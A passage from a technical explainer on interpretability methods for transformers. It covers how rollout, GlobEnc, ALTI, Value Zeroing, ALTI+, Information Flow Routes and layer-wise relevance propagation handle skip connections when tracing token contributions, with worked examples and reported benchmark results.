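The learned weights look partly like an ordinary skip connection. In a 16-layer model, each sublayer gave the most weight to the output just before it. The embedding also kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially in the inputs to attention, and a few layers gave large weights to much earlier outputs. Letting the weights vary by token helped. The loss was 1.737 with token-dependent weights, 1.749 with fixed weights, and 1.766 for a standard model. Using different depth weights for different parts of the vector made the block version slightly worse, so one weight per source seems to be enough.

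How widely a model spreads its depth weights depends a lot on how it computes them. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, Su (2026) measured the effective number of sources, which is $k$ when a model spreads its weight evenly over $k$ of them. In a 24-layer model with access to all 49 sources, the effective number for the final read was 19. It rose to 37 when Su computed the weights from only 64 of each vector's 1,024 entries. In the block version, the same change raised it from 3.6 to 5.5 out of nine, while the loss fell by about 1%. So two models that predict text about equally well can have quite different depth weights.

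### What replaces the identity matrix

Since adding $I$ to $A$ doesn't fit a model with Attention Residuals, an aggregation rule has to keep a separate table for every source.

Let $S_i$ be the table that traces source $i$ back to the input tokens, and $R_l$ the corresponding table for the input to sublayer $l$. The embedding comes straight from the input, so $S_0 = I$. The remaining tables follow in order:

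$$R_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} D_{li}\, S_i, \qquad S_l = \begin{cases} A_l R_l & \text{for attention} \\ R_l & \text{for a feed-forward network} \end{cases}$$

$D_{li}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each token's depth weight for source $i$. Each token's weights sum to one across sources, so each row of $R_l$ also sums to one. The identity matrix now appears only as the table for the embedding, and the diagonal matrices replace rollout's $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.

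A small case shows why no choice of attention shares could achieve the same thing. Take two attention sublayers without feed-forward networks. Let the input to the second give weight 0.3 to the embedding and 0.7 to the first sublayer's output. Let the final read give 0.5 to the embedding, 0.1 to the first output and 0.4 to the second. The rule then gives

$$0.5\,I + 0.1\,A_1 + 0.4\,A_2(0.3\,I + 0.7\,A_1) = 0.5\,I + 0.1\,A_1 + 0.12\,A_2 + 0.28\,A_2A_1$$

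Rollout with shares $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ also expands into four terms. The weight of $I$ times the weight of $A_2A_1$ always equals the weight of $A_1$ times the weight of $A_2$, since both products equal $\alpha_1\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)$. For the weights here, the first product is 0.14 and the second is 0.012, so rollout can't reproduce them even with a separate share for each layer.

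With the attention matrices from the three-token example, the scores for the first token become $(0.582,\ 0.234,\ 0.184)$, compared with $(0.370,\ 0.334,\ 0.296)$ under rollout. The tokens rank in the same order, but the first token's lead is much larger because half of the final vector's weight is assigned directly to its own embedding.

This rule still treats weights as contributions, which is the mistake that vector lengths expose in ordinary attention. The model rescales outputs when it computes the depth weights, but then applies those weights to the original vectors. A source with weight 0.1 and length 10 therefore contributes a longer vector than one with weight 0.5 and length 1. A better version would replace each weight with

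$$\frac{m_{li}\,\lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_k m_{lk}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}$$

for each token, though this still ignores direction. The block version brings back part of the original problem as well. A block's total is a plain sum, so one has to work out how much each sublayer contributed to it, and outputs within a block can reinforce or cancel one another before the model assigns a depth weight.

Hyper-connections, another recent replacement for the skip connection, would need a different rule. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes them as carrying several parallel streams for each token. At every sublayer, one set of learned weights combines the streams into an input, another distributes the output among them, and a small matrix mixes the streams with each other. This matrix replaces the skip connection's fixed weight of 1. An attribution rule would have to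 keep one table per stream and mix the tables the way the streams are mixed, again adjusting for the lengths of the vectors.

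## Contribution matrices that already include the skip connection

GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing, three methods from 2022 and 2023, keep rollout's multiplication but change what it multiplies. In place of $\tfrac12(I + A_l)$, each of them builds a contribution matrix $C_l$ from the vectors in the layer, and the scores are

$$R_L = C_L\, C_{L-1} \cdots C_1$$

GlobEnc and ALTI add the skip vector $x_i$ to token $i$'s own contribution before measuring it. The diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ therefore already includes the skip connection, and these methods don't need a chosen attention share. Adding the identity matrix as well would count the skip connection twice. For example, a row of $(0.8,\ 0.15,\ 0.05)$ would become $(0.9,\ 0.075,\ 0.025)$ after renormalization, which halves the other tokens' contributions. Value Zeroing treats the diagonal differently, which causes a problem when the layers'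 matrices are multiplied.

### GlobEnc: vector lengths after both normalisations

GlobEnc starts from the norm-based decomposition of Kobayashi and colleagues, which writes the attention block's output at position $i$ as a sum of vectors, one for each token $j$. Call these vectors $z_{ij}$ and their sum $z_i$. In a post-norm model such as BERT, the layer then computes $\text{LN}(z_i + \text{FFN}(z_i))$. The $z_i$ inside the brackets, which arrives through the second skip connection, is easy to divide among the tokens because it is already a sum. The feed-forward network's output isn't, because the network is non-linear. GlobEnc leaves that output out and measures

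$$C_{ij} = \left\lVert \frac{z_{ij} - m(z_{ij})}{s_i} \odot \gamma_2 \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\gamma_2$ is the learned vector of the second normalisation, and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the full sum $z_i + \text{FFN}(z_i)$.

*GlobEnc* points out that the feed-forward network keeps some influence through $s_i$. That influence is very limited because $s_i$ is the same for every token $j$, so it can't change how row $i$ divides its credit. It matters only if the rows aren't rescaled to sum to one before the multiplication. The published formula doesn't mention rescaling. Without it, paths through positions whose rows have large totals get extra weight.

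The matrix also gives other tokens more credit than the context-mixing ratio does, because GlobEnc measures the length of each token's vector separately instead of the length of the vectors' sum.

### What the ablation on BERT found

To find out which parts of the method matter, *GlobEnc* compares eight versions of the layer matrix. The researchers trained BERT-base on three tasks: the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and hate speech detection (HateXplain). They multiplied each kind of matrix over the 12 layers, took the CLS row, and computed its rank correlation with gradient saliency, using the variant that multiplies the gradient by the embedding. These are the averages over the validation sets:

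| Matrix used in each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights and the identity, half each (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights with the measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths and the identity, half each | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
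| Vector lengths, skip vector included | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, after the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, after both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Standard deviations across examples range from 0.09 to 0.28. Ordinary rollout is almost uncorrelated with saliency on two of the tasks and negatively correlated on SST-2, where adding half the identity to the raw weights made them do worse. Abnar and Zuidema found a weak positive correlation on SST-2, but they used a smaller model and a different gradient score.

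*GlobEnc* attributes the gap between the second and third rows to the mixing ratio, and concludes that an accurate ratio is very important. The comparison is less clean than that. The third row takes each token's ratio $r_i$ from GlobEnc's own vectors, so it is no longer a method based on attention weights alone. It also sets the diagonal of $A$ to zero and rescales the rest of the row, so that exactly $r_i$ goes to the other tokens:

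$$C_{ii} = 1 - r_i, \qquad C_{ij} = r_i\,\frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ii}} \quad (j \ne i)$$

The change to the diagonal turns out to be mostly harmless. By the earlier relation between the ratio and the attention share, the same row comes from $(1-\alpha_i)I + \alpha_i A$ with $\alpha_i = r_i/(1 - A_{ii})$. In the three-token example, the first token's row in layer 1 was $(0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$. With a ratio of 0.2 it becomes $(0.8,\ 0.15,\ 0.05)$, which is what an attention share of 0.25 would give. Removing the diagonal is thus just a way of choosing a separate share for each token. (The share exceeds one if $r_i$ is larger than $1 - A_{ii}$, which a low ratio makes unlikely.)

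The use of vector lengths is a more serious confound. Comparing the fifth and sixth rows of the table avoids it, because both use lengths throughout. Measuring the skip vector instead of giving it a fixed share of one half still raises the correlation by 0.18 to 0.25. This is better evidence against equal weighting than the comparison *GlobEnc* emphasises, but it doesn't show why measuring helps. Measuring the skip vector lowers the average attention share and also lets it vary between tokens and layers. The ablation doesn't include a version with a constant share of about 0.2, which would have separated these two effects.

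On SST-2 and MNLI, replacing weights with vector lengths helped more than correcting the share. Replacing the weights while keeping the fixed half (second row to fifth) added 0.72 on SST-2 and 0.60 on MNLI, while correcting the share (second row to third) added 0.43 and 0.32. On HateXplain, the two changes helped about equally.

Results were similar for two other encoders: BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and ELECTRA, which learns by detecting words that another network has replaced. On SST-2, rollout's correlation with saliency was −0.25 for BERT-large and −0.37 for ELECTRA, and correcting the attention share raised it only to −0.10 in both. GlobEnc reached 0.83 and 0.64, respectively. Correcting the share was therefore not enough to make attention weights agree with saliency in these models.

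Multiplying the matrices across layers also greatly increased the correlation with saliency. On SST-2 with BERT-base, GlobEnc's matrix for the last layer alone had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.77 for the product of all layers. The product of the first six layers already reached 0.74.

### Why one normalisation is worse than none

In the second-to-last row of the table, including the first normalisation lowers the correlation on SST-2 from 0.73 to −0.21, even though it makes the description of the layer more complete. Adding the second normalisation raises the correlation above 0.73.

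*GlobEnc* looks for the cause in the learned vectors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, which scale each entry of a normalised vector. In BERT, a few of their entries lie more than three standard deviations from the average. The outliers in the two vectors are strongly negatively correlated, so the second normalisation tends to shrink entries that the first enlarges.

A small example shows how this could distort the scores. Suppose one token contributes $(3,\ 0.2)$ and another $(1,\ 1)$. The first vector is about twice as long. If $\gamma_1$ is $(1,\ 10)$, the vectors become $(3,\ 2)$ and $(1,\ 10)$, and the second is nearly three times as long. If $\gamma_2$ is $(1,\ 0.1)$, it restores the original vectors and their order. Scores measured between the two normalisations would therefore include a distortion that $\gamma_2$ later removes.

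The researchers present this cancellation as speculation, but they did check that the multiplication doesn't cause the problem. For 256 SST-2 sentences, they compared each layer's matrix with gradients between that layer's input and output vectors, and the version with only the first normalisation again agreed least. The gradients took about two hours to compute, while the matrices for all the other methods took five seconds.

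### ALTI: closeness to the output

ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, covers only the attention block and its normalisation, the part of the layer where GlobEnc's scores collapse. Ferrando and colleagues use the same decomposition but replace length with closeness to the output. Let $y_i$ be the block's output at position $i$ and $t_{ij}$ the vector that token $j$ contributes to it, with the skip vector included in $t_{ii}$. Their score is

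$$C_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij} \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ik} \rVert_1\big)}$$

The L1 norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A contribution gets a high score if it is close to the output, and zero if it is further from the output than the zero vector is. Dividing by the total makes each row sum to one, so the product of the matrices can be interpreted as in rollout.

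Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for this choice, one for using distance and the other for using L1:

- Individual tokens' contributions point in different directions, so two contributions of equal length can affect the output very differently.
- A few entries in transformer vectors are much larger than the rest. Ordinary length squares every entry, so an entry ten times larger than another counts a hundred times as much. In an L1 sum it counts ten times as much.

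ALTI computes the numerator by scoring each entry of a contribution, adding the scores, and replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose the output has a 5 in some position. A contribution of 3 in that position scores 3 because it brings the sum 3 closer to 5. A contribution of −2 scores −2 because it moves the sum 2 further away. A contribution of 7 also scores only 3 because it overshoots by 2.

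Take a token whose own contribution is $(4,\ 1)$, with two other tokens contributing $(1,\ 2)$ and $(-2,\ 1)$. The output is $(3,\ 4)$, ignoring biases. The two methods divide the credit as follows:

| | Own vector (4, 1) | Token A (1, 2) | Token B (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.12 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Share by length | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| L1 closeness before clipping | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Share under ALTI | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

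Tokens A and B contribute equally long vectors, but B's mostly opposes the output, so ALTI gives all of the context's credit to A. The scores therefore reflect direction, but they don't show opposition. B lowered the first entry of the output from 5 to 3, yet it gets a score of zero, the same as a token that contributed nothing.

The formula can become undefined when contributions cancel. If a token's own vector is $4v$ and the context adds $-3v$, the output is $v$. Both contributions are further from $v$ than zero is, so the formula clips both scores to zero, which makes the denominator zero. Exact cancellation is improbable with hundreds of entries, but partial cancellation pushes the scores in the same direction.

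### ALTI in removal tests

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by removing tokens rather than comparing it with gradients. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on sentiment data from SST-2, IMDB (longer film reviews) and Yelp (business reviews), and on a task where the model predicts whether a masked verb is singular or plural. The table gives BERT's comprehensiveness (higher is better), then its sufficiency (lower is better). Integrated gradients, the gradient method that did best on average, adds up gradients along a path from an input of mask tokens to the real input.

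| Task | Rollout | GlobEnc | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.317 / 0.044 |
| Yelp | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.255 / 0.022 |
| IMDB | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.308 / 0.031 |
| Verb number | 0.108 / 0.292 | 0.251 / 0.178 | 0.315 / 0.171 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI had the best comprehensiveness in all 12 combinations of model and task, and the best sufficiency in all but BERT on Yelp, where another version of integrated gradients tied with it. Averaged over the experiments, it improved on integrated gradients by 58% in comprehensiveness and 38% in sufficiency. Elsewhere, the paper reports a lower comprehensiveness of 0.221 for ALTI on Yelp, which would still be the highest.

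GlobEnc also beat rollout on both measures in all 12 combinations, so its advantage over rollout doesn't depend on using gradients as the reference. On BERT, however, it beat integrated gradients only in comprehensiveness on Yelp.

Most of ALTI's improvement comes from measuring each contribution by its distance to the output instead of its length. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.134 with lengths and 0.300 with Euclidean distance. Switching to L1 distance raised it only to 0.317, but the same switch mattered more for RoBERTa, raising comprehensiveness from 0.230 to 0.269. The 0.134 comes from lengths measured after the first normalisation, the version that did badly in GlobEnc's ablation, so part of the gap may reflect that weakness. GlobEnc, which includes both normalisations, still got only 0.174.

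The two papers report different effects from the second normalisation. Adding it to GlobEnc turned a useless score into a good one. Ferrando and colleagues added it to ALTI and found a negligible effect across ten BERT models, and they saw the same pattern in other models and datasets. These results are compatible if outlier entries distort lengths much more than they distort ALTI's distances, but neither paper tested this directly.

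ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Ferrando and colleagues count this as robustness, reasoning that models with nearly identical predictions should get similar explanations. This is weaker evidence for ALTI than the removal tests, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and a rule that ignored the model altogether would give all ten models the same rankings.

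Neither ALTI nor GlobEnc includes the classifier on top of BERT. Like rollout, they give one set of scores for an input, regardless of the class being explained.

### Value Zeroing and its diagonal

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* avoids decomposing the output at all. Its method, Value Zeroing, replaces token $j$'s value vector with zeros in every head of a layer, recomputes the layer's output at position $i$, and measures how far that output has turned:

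$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(x_i'^{\,(-j)},\ x_i'\big)$$

Here $x_i'$ is the layer's normal output and $x_i'^{\,(-j)}$ is its output without token $j$'s value. This score identified the deciding words in the masked-word test described earlier. It covers both normalisations and the feed-forward network. Using Euclidean distance or a rank correlation instead of the cosine gave the same pattern of results.

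The queries, keys and attention weights stay the same. Deleting the token from the layer's input would change them, and the scores would then describe a different attention pattern. The blog post *Value Zeroing* gives the example of a review that says a movie is great and that the writer really liked it. Masking "great" doesn't lower the model's confidence, because attention shifts to "liked". One could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use "great" in the original sentence.

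*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* checked the scores layer by layer on the same masked-word sentences. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's vector for the masked word to measure how clearly it encoded singular or plural. In pretrained BERT, Value Zeroing tended to give the deciding word more weight in layers where the classifier did better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across layers. For the single-layer versions of GlobEnc and ALTI, the correlation was −0.01. The gap is wide, though the figures are imprecise because they compare only 12 layers.

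Value Zeroing scores are harder to combine across layers because they leave out the part of each token that the skip connection preserves. Zeroing a token's own value vector doesn't remove its skip vector, which still reaches the output, so the diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ measures only what the token gains by attending to itself. GlobEnc and ALTI include the preserved part on the diagonal.

Suppose that zeroing each of three tokens changes the first token's output by cosine distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The layer has left this token almost unchanged. But rescaling the distances to sum to one gives the row $(0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.25)$, in which three quarters of the first token's output seems to come from the other two tokens. A layer with ten times as much mixing, with distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, would produce the same row.

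The researchers aggregate these scores with rollout, but the paper doesn't specify whether this includes adding the identity matrix. Without it, the product treats every layer as if attention's output had replaced the old vector. With it, the row becomes $(0.625,\ 0.25,\ 0.125)$, and the skip connection gets a fixed weight of 0.5 on top of whatever the diagonal already held. Both versions discard the measured size of the change, which shows how much the layer mixed.

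The paper defends leaving the skip connection alone by arguing that the skip vector dominates the context-mixing ratio, and that the ratio doesn't account for the context this vector already contains from earlier layers. That is a fair objection to reading a low ratio as a sign that BERT hardly uses context, but it doesn't help with tracing tokens through the stack, because the product of the layers' matrices already accounts for earlier mixing. If the skip vector at position 5 contains information from position 2, the lower layers' matrices assign that part to position 2. They can do so only if the upper layer's matrix assigns the right amount of credit to position 5.

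The problem can also affect how one reads a single map. The *Value Zeroing* post describes RoBERTa's scores for a sentence containing "either you win the game or you [masked verb] the game". Early layers mostly mix neighbouring words, and layers 4 to 7 mix matching words in the two halves, such as "win" and the masked verb. In the last layer only the diagonal is high, from which the post concludes that hardly any mixing happens there. But after rescaling, a high diagonal shows only that each token's own value vector mattered more than the other tokens' did. The original distances are needed to tell whether any of them mattered much.

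Value Zeroing needs no training and works with any transformer that has value vectors, but it must recompute part of each layer once per token. Inseq, a software library for attribution in text generation, lists it among the new methods in its *v0.6.0* release notes.

### ALTI+ for encoder-decoder models

Translation models often have an encoder stack that reads the source sentence and a decoder stack that writes the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer attends to the part of the translation already written (the target prefix) and then, through cross-attention, to the encoder's output. The cross-attention matrix has target tokens as rows and source tokens as columns. Its skip connection carries a vector from the target side, which has no matching column, so adding an identity matrix can't account for it.

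Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, solve this with ALTI+, a version of ALTI. ALTI+ treats the skip vector in cross-attention as a contribution, like those of the source tokens, and scores each contribution by its closeness to the output. The skip vector's score is the target prefix's share, which ALTI+ divides among the prefix tokens in proportion to the layer's self-attention scores. For example, if the source gets 0.6 and the skip vector 0.4, and two prefix tokens have self-attention scores of 0.75 and 0.25, those tokens get 0.3 and 0.1.

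Let $S_l$ hold the shares that decoder layer $l$ gives to the encoder's outputs, $P_l$ the shares it gives to the target prefix, and $E$ the product of the encoder's matrices. The source scores then build up layer by layer, starting from $R_0 = 0$:

$$R_l = P_l\, R_{l-1} + S_l\, E$$

The first term is source information that reached the prefix positions in lower layers, and the second is what the layer takes directly from the source. If every position in a two-layer decoder gave the source a share of 0.3 in each layer, the source's total would be $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51$, and the prefix would get the other 0.49. Because the two scores sum to one, a user can see how much a model relies on the source and how much on the prefix for a given word.

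In a German–English model, the ALTI+ matrix matched human word alignments better than the earlier measures. In the fifth of the six decoder layers, its alignment error rate was 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for attention weights and 41.4% for vector lengths. Matching human alignments is a test of plausibility, though, and according to the paper, a faithful explanation need not resemble a human alignment.

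Cross-attention often gives the end-of-sentence token a lot of weight, but ALTI+ gives it almost no credit. The skip vector's share rose with the attention to this token, and the correlation was high in almost every layer. Attending to the token seems to be how the model takes little from the source when the next word depends on the target words before it. A rule based on attention weights would therefore attribute the prediction to a token that contributed almost nothing.

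The researchers also made the model produce translations unrelated to the source by inserting an unknown token into the target prefix. The source's contribution, as measured by ALTI+, fell sharply in these cases. It was similarly low when a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, which have much less training data than French or Spanish.

ALTI attributed 41% of a final encoder vector to the input token at the same position in the German–English model, and over 47% in the multilingual one. Brunner and colleagues' gradient estimate for BERT was about 11%. Because the models also differ, it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the methods.

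### Information Flow Routes

All the rules above score every input token by adding up every path. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use ALTI's measure to extract a small graph of the most important connections behind one prediction. The algorithm works backwards:

1. Start from the final vector at the position where the model predicts the next token.
2. Score every vector that was added to make it, using ALTI's closeness formula.
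3. Keep the connections that score above a threshold, such as 0.04.
4. Repeat from each vector at the lower end of a kept connection, until the graph reaches the input.

Each layer has two steps in this graph. At the attention step, the method weighs the skip vector against a separate vector for every head and token. At the feed-forward step, it weighs the skip vector against the network's whole output. The method therefore records when the feed-forward network matters, which GlobEnc and ALTI don't do. It doesn't record whether the network strengthened one token's information and weakened another's.

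The scores for connections differ from ALTI's because clipping makes them depend on how finely one divides the sum. In the earlier example, the token's own vector scored 0.50 when tokens A and B were scored separately. Its score rises to 0.60 if one first adds A and B, giving $(-1,\ 3)$. Ferrando and Voita note a related effect, that feed-forward networks usually score higher than attention heads because the networks aren't divided into smaller parts.

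The algorithm also doesn't multiply scores along a path. With a threshold of 0.04, it keeps a path whose connections each score 0.05, although rollout would multiply the scores and pass only 0.25% of the credit through two such connections. The graph shows which connections were important where they occurred, but doesn't give a total for each input token.

Ferrando and Voita compared their graphs with circuits, sets of components that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small by activation patching. Patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on a contrasting input and records the change in the prediction. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The graphs contained most of the circuits' attention heads, along with some general-purpose heads that were also active on the contrasting inputs.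 This agreement is indirect evidence for the method, because the researchers didn't remove the selected connections to see whether the prediction changed. Their method processed 50 examples in 5 seconds, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

They also argue that patching depends too much on the contrasting input. An earlier study of a circuit that predicts a year later than the one given used years ending in 01 as the contrast. The same heads mattered for those inputs, which makes sense because the model still has to avoid predicting 00. The heads specific to the task became less important only with years ending in 00.

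The graphs for Llama 2 7B include an extreme case of the skip connection's dominance. At the first full stop in a text, attention and the feed-forward networks contributed almost nothing except in the first and last few layers, so the skip connection carried the vector through most of the model nearly unchanged. Later tokens attended to the full stop as they would to the marker that opens a text. This happened even when the full stop only marked an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

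## Splitting the sum at a skip connection in proportion to its terms

GlobEnc and ALTI score each vector within its own layer, without accounting for what later layers do with it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead takes the model's score for one class or one next word and passes it backward, layer by layer, until every input token has a part of it. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to find which pixels contributed to an image classifier's output. At a skip connection, LRP splits the score in proportion to the numbers that the model adds there, so no one has to choose a share for attention.

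### The rule for an addition

LRP assigns part of the output score to every number inside the network and calls that part the number's relevance, $R$. When the network adds two numbers, $z = a + b$, each receives relevance in proportion to its value:

$$R_a = \frac{a}{a+b}\,R, \qquad R_b = \frac{b}{a+b}\,R$$

At a skip connection, $a$ is one entry of the skip vector and $b$ is the corresponding entry of the attention output. These vectors have 768 entries in BERT-base, so LRP makes 768 separate splits for each token. A token's score is the sum of its entries' scores.

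Suppose $a = 3$, $b = -2$ and $R = 1$. The terms add up to 1, so $a$ gets a relevance of 3 and $b$ gets −2. These add up to 1, the relevance that came in. In LRP, this is called conservation. If it holds at every step, the token scores add up to the model's output score, whereas rollout's token scores always add up to 1.

The negative score means that $b$ lowered the result, and $a$ gets more than the whole because it also offsets $b$. Signed relevance can therefore represent the erasure that Csordás and colleagues inferred in Llama. If $b$ comes from attention, the attention share here is −2 and the skip connection's share is 3. The earlier formula $g/(1+g)$ gives the same −2 for a gain of −2/3.

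The proportional rule also gives the same answer however one groups a longer sum. Suppose the residual stream is $v_0 + v_1 + v_2$, an embedding plus two sublayer outputs. Whether one groups it as $(v_0 + v_1) + v_2$ or $v_0 + (v_1 + v_2)$, each term's relevance is its own value divided by the total. If one instead halves the relevance at every addition, the result depends on the grouping. The first grouping gives $v_2$ one half and the other terms a quarter each, while the second gives the half to $v_0$. This counts against equal weighting whatever the measured lengths are.

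Some LRP methods still split relevance equally. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) divides the relevance at a skip connection by the number of inputs, usually two, so terms of 3 and −2 would each get half.

### When the terms nearly cancel

If $b$ is −2.99 instead, the sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 splits into 300 and −299. A tiny change in either term would then change both scores greatly. The usual remedy is to add a small number $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the scores shrink to 150 and −149.5, but they add up to only 0.5 because $\varepsilon$ absorbs the other half of the relevance.

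A nearly cancelled sum doesn't always cause this problem. The score of $a$ equals $a \times R/z$. If $R$ equals $z$ times the slope of the output with respect to $z$, then $R/z$ is that slope, which stays moderate even when $z$ is small. With a slope of 1, the sum of 0.01 would have a relevance of 0.01, and the terms would get 3 and −2.99. The scores become very large if an earlier step assigned a lot of relevance to a sum near zero, or if the terms are huge.

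The second case appears in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), which brought LRP to vision transformers. Its example adds $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$. The sum is always 1, but for $a = 10$ the two terms get relevance scores of about 22,026 and −22,025, which are useless individually even though their total is correct.

### Normalised relevance, with the identity matrix added again

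An earlier adaptation, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used LRP to measure how much each attention head mattered but did not trace relevance back to the input tokens. Chefer and colleagues traced it through the whole model, so they had to handle matrix products as well as additions. They proved that the proportional rule conserves relevance at an addition but generally not at a product. In $y = uv$, each factor accounts for the whole of $y$, so each would receive all of $R$ and the total would double.

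They fix both problems by rescaling. Let $S$ be the relevance that arrives, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the proportional rule assigns to the two inputs. The rescaled total for $u$ is

$$\bar S_u = \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}\,S$$

and $v$ gets the rest. No input can now receive more than the whole. But 3 and −2 become 0.6 and 0.4, so the route that lowered the result gets positive credit. With 3 and −2.99 the shares are 0.501 and 0.499. The more completely the two routes cancel, the closer this rule comes to equal weighting.

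The final scores don't come directly from this backward pass. For each layer, Chefer and colleagues take the relevance $R_l$ of the attention matrix, multiply it entry by entry by the gradient of the chosen class, set negative values to zero and average over the heads. Then they add the identity matrix and multiply the layers:

$$\bar A_l = I + \text{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_l \odot R_l\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A_L \cdots \bar A_1$$

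The skip connection again has a fixed weight of one, regardless of the share it received during relevance propagation. (A simpler rule that they published later the same year uses the attention weights in place of $R_l$.) The paper numbers its layers from the output, so using its matrix product with layers numbered from the input reverses the order of multiplication.

They tested the method on ImageNet photographs by masking pixels and recording a vision transformer's accuracy. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 41.9% for an ordinary version of LRP (lower is better). When they masked the least relevant pixels first, the figures were 54.2%, 53.1% and 43.5% (higher is better). Using only the last layer's gradient-weighted relevance, without multiplying across layers, gave 18.0% on the first test.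 Most of the improvement on that test therefore came from the relevance and gradients in one layer, and multiplying across layers, with the added identity matrix, contributed about one point.

### Holding attention and normalisation constant

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) points out that gradient × input already splits a sum in proportion to its terms. The method multiplies each number by the slope of the output with respect to it. In a sum $a + b$, both terms have the same slope $g$ as the total, so they receive relevance $ag$ and $bg$, which are proportional shares of the sum's relevance $(a+b)g$. A program that computes gradients therefore needs no special code for skip connections.

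Conservation fails elsewhere. Doubling a vector before layer normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged, so the output hardly depends on the vector's scale, and gradient × input assigns it almost no relevance in total:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the vector before normalisation, $y$ is the result, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, one millionth of the relevance remains. In a pre-norm model, this loss affects the branch through attention but not the skip connection, which distorts the balance between them. Attention heads also break conservation, because each token affects the output through both its value and the attention weights.

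Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants when computing gradients. The attention block then becomes the same sum of vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured by length, but LRP scores each vector by its dot product with the gradient $g$. The skip vector $x_i$ scores $x_i \cdot g$, and a vector $y_j$ from another token scores $y_j \cdot g$. Even a long vector scores zero if it is at right angles to $g$, because, to a first approximation, moving the sum in that direction would not change the output.

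The tests started from a text of unknown-word placeholders and restored the most relevant words first. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. On SST-2 film reviews, random order scored 0.664, attention flow 0.711, rollout 0.713 and plain gradient × input 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant raised this last score to 0.855, while holding only the normalisation constant raised it to 0.907. Doing both gave 0.908, so nearly all of the gain on this dataset came from the change to normalisation.

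The token scores nearly added up to the model's output, and the paper attributes the small gaps to biases. But the method gives no relevance to queries and keys, so it can't account for a word's role in directing attention to another word. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also points out that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside attention blocks and left out the feed-forward network's activation function.

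### Relevance for the attention weights

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended the rules to the parts that Ali and colleagues had held constant, except the divisor in the normalisation. They justified this exception with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line near a chosen point.

For the softmax, with scores $x_i$, weights $s_i$ and incoming relevance $R_i$, the line gives

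$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive 0.24 and 0, and the remaining 0.76 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax produces equal positive weights even when every score is zero, so its inputs can't account for all of its output.

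Requiring full conservation here causes the explosion described above. Some earlier rules passed relevance from a positive attention weight to a score of zero, and the next step divided by a number close to zero. On a question about Mount Everest, two such rules produced relevances of around $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's were between −4 and 4.

At a product, each factor gets half:

$$R_{A_{ij}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip} + \varepsilon}\,R_{ip}$$

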